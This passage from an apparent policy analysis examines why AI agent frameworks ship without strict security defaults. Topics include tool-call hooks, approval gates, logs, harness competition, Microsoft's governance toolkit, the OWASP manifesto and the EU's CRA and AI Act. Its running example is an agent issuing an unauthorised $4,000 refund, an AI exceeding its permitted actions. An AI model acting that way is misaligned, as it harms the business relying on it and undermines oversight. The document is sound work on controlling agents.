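Metere is a consultant who offers a rival version of OpenClaw, called enclawed, so he benefits if readers accept that OpenClaw can't change. His own design also weakens that argument, because a single setting at startup lets enclawed's operator choose between a strict mode and an open mode, which preserves OpenClaw's behaviour and only gives warnings. If one program can contain both, OpenClaw could at least offer a strict mode, though this wouldn't help users who never turn it on.

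Agent frameworks have a similar identity problem, since developers expect a general library to run whatever tools they give it. Metere's comparison table lists LangChain as a library whose security depends on the application around it. Yet some projects have tightened their defaults even though they already had users. PraisonAI did so for handoffs, and Electron did so twice.

### Which controls should be well built

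Maintainers have reasons to build some controls well even if they never think about attacks. A trace helps their own engineers find bugs and gives a company something to host, saved state lets a long task survive a crash, and a pause lets a conversation wait for an answer. If incentives matter, denying calls by default, checking argument values and protecting a log against changes should be weaker than these, because they are useful mainly when something goes wrong and can make a demonstration fail.

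| Control | Other benefit to maintainers | What the eight frameworks provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traces | Debugging, hosted products | On by default in OpenAI's SDK, with export options in the others |
| Saved state | Recovery from crashes | Three saving modes in LangGraph; storable paused runs in OpenAI's SDK |
| Pausing for a person | Long conversations, sales to cautious buyers | Ready-made in six; CrewAI and LlamaIndex leave it to the integrator's code |
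| Hooks before a tool call | Retries, logging, customization | Able to refuse a call in seven |
| Denying unconfigured tools | Little | None does so by default |
| Checking argument values against a policy | Little | Integrators write the rule in all eight |
| Tamper-evident logs | Some sales to regulated companies | None by default |

The pattern fits the prediction well, but this is an inference and not an independent test, because the findings came before the prediction. No researcher has measured how maintainers choose which controls to build. There are also exceptions. Strands has an approval handler that, once added, stops every tool that isn't on an allowed list, though the argument predicts that maintainers avoid such strict behaviour. Google has a commercial reason to make pausing reliable, yet in June 2026 ADK's confirmation feature didn't work with two of its own session storage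 services.

A fair test would use future releases. Researchers could sort possible features into the two groups now, then count how many from each group the eight frameworks add or turn on by default during 2027. They would have to publish the sorting rules first, since almost any feature can be described afterward as helpful for debugging.

### Youth, difficulty and weak demand

Agent frameworks may be too young to have good defaults. Zhang and colleagues date the public code repositories for OpenAI's SDK, Google ADK and Microsoft Agent Framework to March and April 2025. Their maintainers have had less than two years to learn what goes wrong, and a strict default set early could be the wrong one.

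Age probably explains some of the gap, but the web's history suggests that time alone won't close it. Forged requests had been a problem for two decades when Likaj and colleagues found that most web frameworks still had no defence enabled by default. Age also doesn't explain the differences between agent frameworks well. LlamaIndex is among the oldest of the eight, but the much newer OpenAI SDK has better ways to refuse a call.

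Design difficulty explains the lack of some controls better than incentives do. Incentives may have little to do with the lack of a refund check, because even a maintainer with unlimited money would need the shop's help to write one.

Other gaps can't be excused this way. OpenAI could change the default of an existing setting so that its input guardrails finish before the agent starts. Maintainers could add a local hash-chained log to a framework with little code and no knowledge of refunds. Incentives look most important in these cases, because the work is easy and the main drawback is slower replies or extra storage for users who don't need the control.

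Those costs may also be the whole explanation. If most agents only search documents, most integrators might not think a tamper-evident log is worth its costs, even when they understand what it does. Then *V* + *T* would be less than *c* in the formula, and the log wouldn't be underbuilt. Researchers could test this by asking integrators what they would pay or give up for particular controls, and comparing the answers of those whose agents handle money with everyone else's.

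### Controls that spread anyway

Maintainers have added many controls that can refuse or hold a call. Recent releases have extended OpenAI's tool guardrails to local MCP servers, let LangChain's approval rules depend on a call's arguments, and given Strands a named action for denying a call. These releases suggest that maintainers have some reason to build controls and do not neglect them. However, all of these features are still opt-in, so they are weaker evidence against the claim that maintainers avoid strict defaults.

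Competition can spread a control quickly. Barbaste and colleagues compared the same coding harnesses in April and July 2026. In April, hooks that users could write were a distinctive feature of Claude Code. By July, nine of the eleven harnesses had them. Codex had copied the names of Claude Code's hook events exactly, and the hooks in Mistral Vibe could deny a call or rewrite its input.

OpenAI's motive for copying Claude Code's hook names into Codex may have been to win over Claude Code's users rather than to improve safety, since Codex also gained a tool that imports their sessions and settings. The motive hardly matters to the people these agents affect. With a common format, a company that has written a hook to block dangerous commands has less work to do when it moves to the other product, and outsiders can build checks more easily. Omnigent, an open-source program that Databricks released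 in June 2026, runs other companies' harnesses and applies one set of policies to all of them, partly through their hooks. It blocks an action when it can't complete a policy check.

Users of harnesses switch products easily, but an integrator who has built a refund agent on LangChain would have to rewrite much of it to move to ADK. Competition may therefore be slower between frameworks than between harnesses.

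Microsoft (2026) has released an open-source Agent Governance Toolkit that works with its competitors' frameworks. The toolkit attaches to LangChain's callback handlers, CrewAI's task decorators, ADK's plugins and Microsoft Agent Framework's middleware, so an integrator can add it without rewriting the agent. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that integrations for LlamaIndex and Dify, a platform for building AI applications, were already available in April.

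Microsoft's release of the toolkit is the clearest evidence against the fourth premise, since the company gave away policy controls that it could have sold. It is only a partial exception to the argument, because Microsoft rents out computing and benefits when cautious businesses feel able to run agents. The toolkit is also a separate package, and a developer who doesn't know that a check on refunds is missing won't look for one. Some extension points are also weaker than others, and a LangChain callback handler that only records calls would not stop the $4,000 refund.

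### Large buyers

A large customer can change *g* by refusing to buy without a control. The pricing pages suggest this already works for single sign-on and role-based access, which both companies offer to their biggest customers. LangChain's Enterprise plan lists a review by the customer's information security team as part of the purchase. Barbaste and colleagues found similar pressure in Codex, where a company's administrators can now impose settings that individual users can't override.

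Vendors build the controls that buyers ask about, and standard security reviews mostly cover employees' access to software. A bank could instead ask the vendor to have an agent attempt a forbidden payment, and to show that the framework blocks the call, that it still does so when the policy database is down, and that the record of the attempt survives a crash. Small shops would benefit too if the vendor fixed any failures in the open library, and not only in the Enterprise plan.

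### OWASP's earlier attempt

Security specialists have tried before to persuade framework maintainers by publishing a standard. *Secure Web Application Framework Manifesto* is a draft by Aratyn, Kazerooni and two colleagues at the consultancy Security Compass, hosted by the non-profit Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP). They asked maintainers of web frameworks to turn security features on by default and let developers switch them off explicitly. They allowed weaker defaults only as rare exceptions, for features that would severely reduce speed or convenience.

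Several of the draft's requirements would suit agent frameworks with little change. Under the draft, framework-managed authorization should deny access unless a rule allows it. Frameworks should keep security logs and put their security settings in one place where an auditor can check them. Maintainers should also use the safe method in every tutorial and code sample. Following that last requirement would have prevented OpenAI's and Microsoft's examples from approving calls without asking anyone.

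The surviving copy of the manifesto is version 0.08, and it doesn't seem to have become a standard that frameworks had to meet. It called for automatic protection against forged requests, but in 2021 most web frameworks still didn't turn this on by default, and nobody knows whether the manifesto influenced those that did. It gave maintainers good advice but no new reason to follow it, so *g* stayed about the same.

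Aratyn and colleagues also expected developers to keep making mistakes in their own specialized rules, such as detailed authorization, even in a framework that met every requirement, and this limit applies to the refund.

### What EU law requires, and of whom

Legal duties could change the incentives more directly, because a company that ignores them risks a fine. Two EU laws are relevant, though neither was written for refund agents.

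| Law and who it binds | Relevant duties | When they apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers | Secure settings by default; where relevant, a record of internal activity that users can switch off | 11 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: open-source stewards | A documented cybersecurity policy | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: providers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs; a design that people can oversee | 2 August 2026 in the original text |
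| AI Act: organizations that use high-risk systems | Logs kept for at least six months; competent people assigned to oversight | 2 August 2026 in the original text |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act is rewriting the rules of digital products safety* (2025) explains that manufacturers must build in security by design and by default, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents began on 11 September 2026, and the full Act applies from 11 December 2027.

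The EU's Cyber Resilience Act treats open-source software differently depending on whether supplying it is a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a library without earning money from it doesn't have a manufacturer's duties. An organization that supports open-source software for commercial use over the long term, such as a foundation, can be a steward. Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) lists stewards among those bound by the law, but their duties are light. Article 24, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, requires a documented policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities. It doesn't require secure default settings, and stewards are exempt from the Act's fines.

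Companies such as LangChain may well count as manufacturers instead. The preamble's examples of commercial activity under the Act include a free software platform through which a company sells other services, and LangChain's library and LangSmith seem to fit that description. If regulators agree, these companies will have to provide secure defaults by the end of 2027.

It is less clear what a secure default means for a library that runs other people's tools. The Act doesn't mention tool calls or approvals. A regulator might be satisfied if the framework has no known vulnerabilities and encrypts its connections, but a framework could meet both conditions and still let the $4,000 payment through. The duty to record activity is closer to what the shop needs, because it requires a log that is on unless the user turns it off. Under the Commission's timetable, technical standards are due at various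 dates up to October 2027, and they may determine whether the law affects agents' default settings at all.

The shop probably has no duties under this Act, since it runs the agent on its own server and doesn't supply it to anyone. A company that sells the same agent to other shops would be a manufacturer and would have to check the components it uses, including free ones. That would give it a reason to ask the framework's maintainers about their defaults.

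The AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that issues retail refunds is unlikely to be covered. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, to December 2027 at the latest, so an integrator should check which date applies.

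For an agent that qualifies, the Act puts the duties on the company that supplies the system and the organization that uses it. It requires suppliers of components to help the system's provider comply, but it exempts those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence. A bank that built a credit agent on LangChain would therefore need its own arrangements for logs and oversight. Even LangSmith's longer retention period wouldn't be enough by itself, because it keeps extended traces for 180 days and six months is at least 181.
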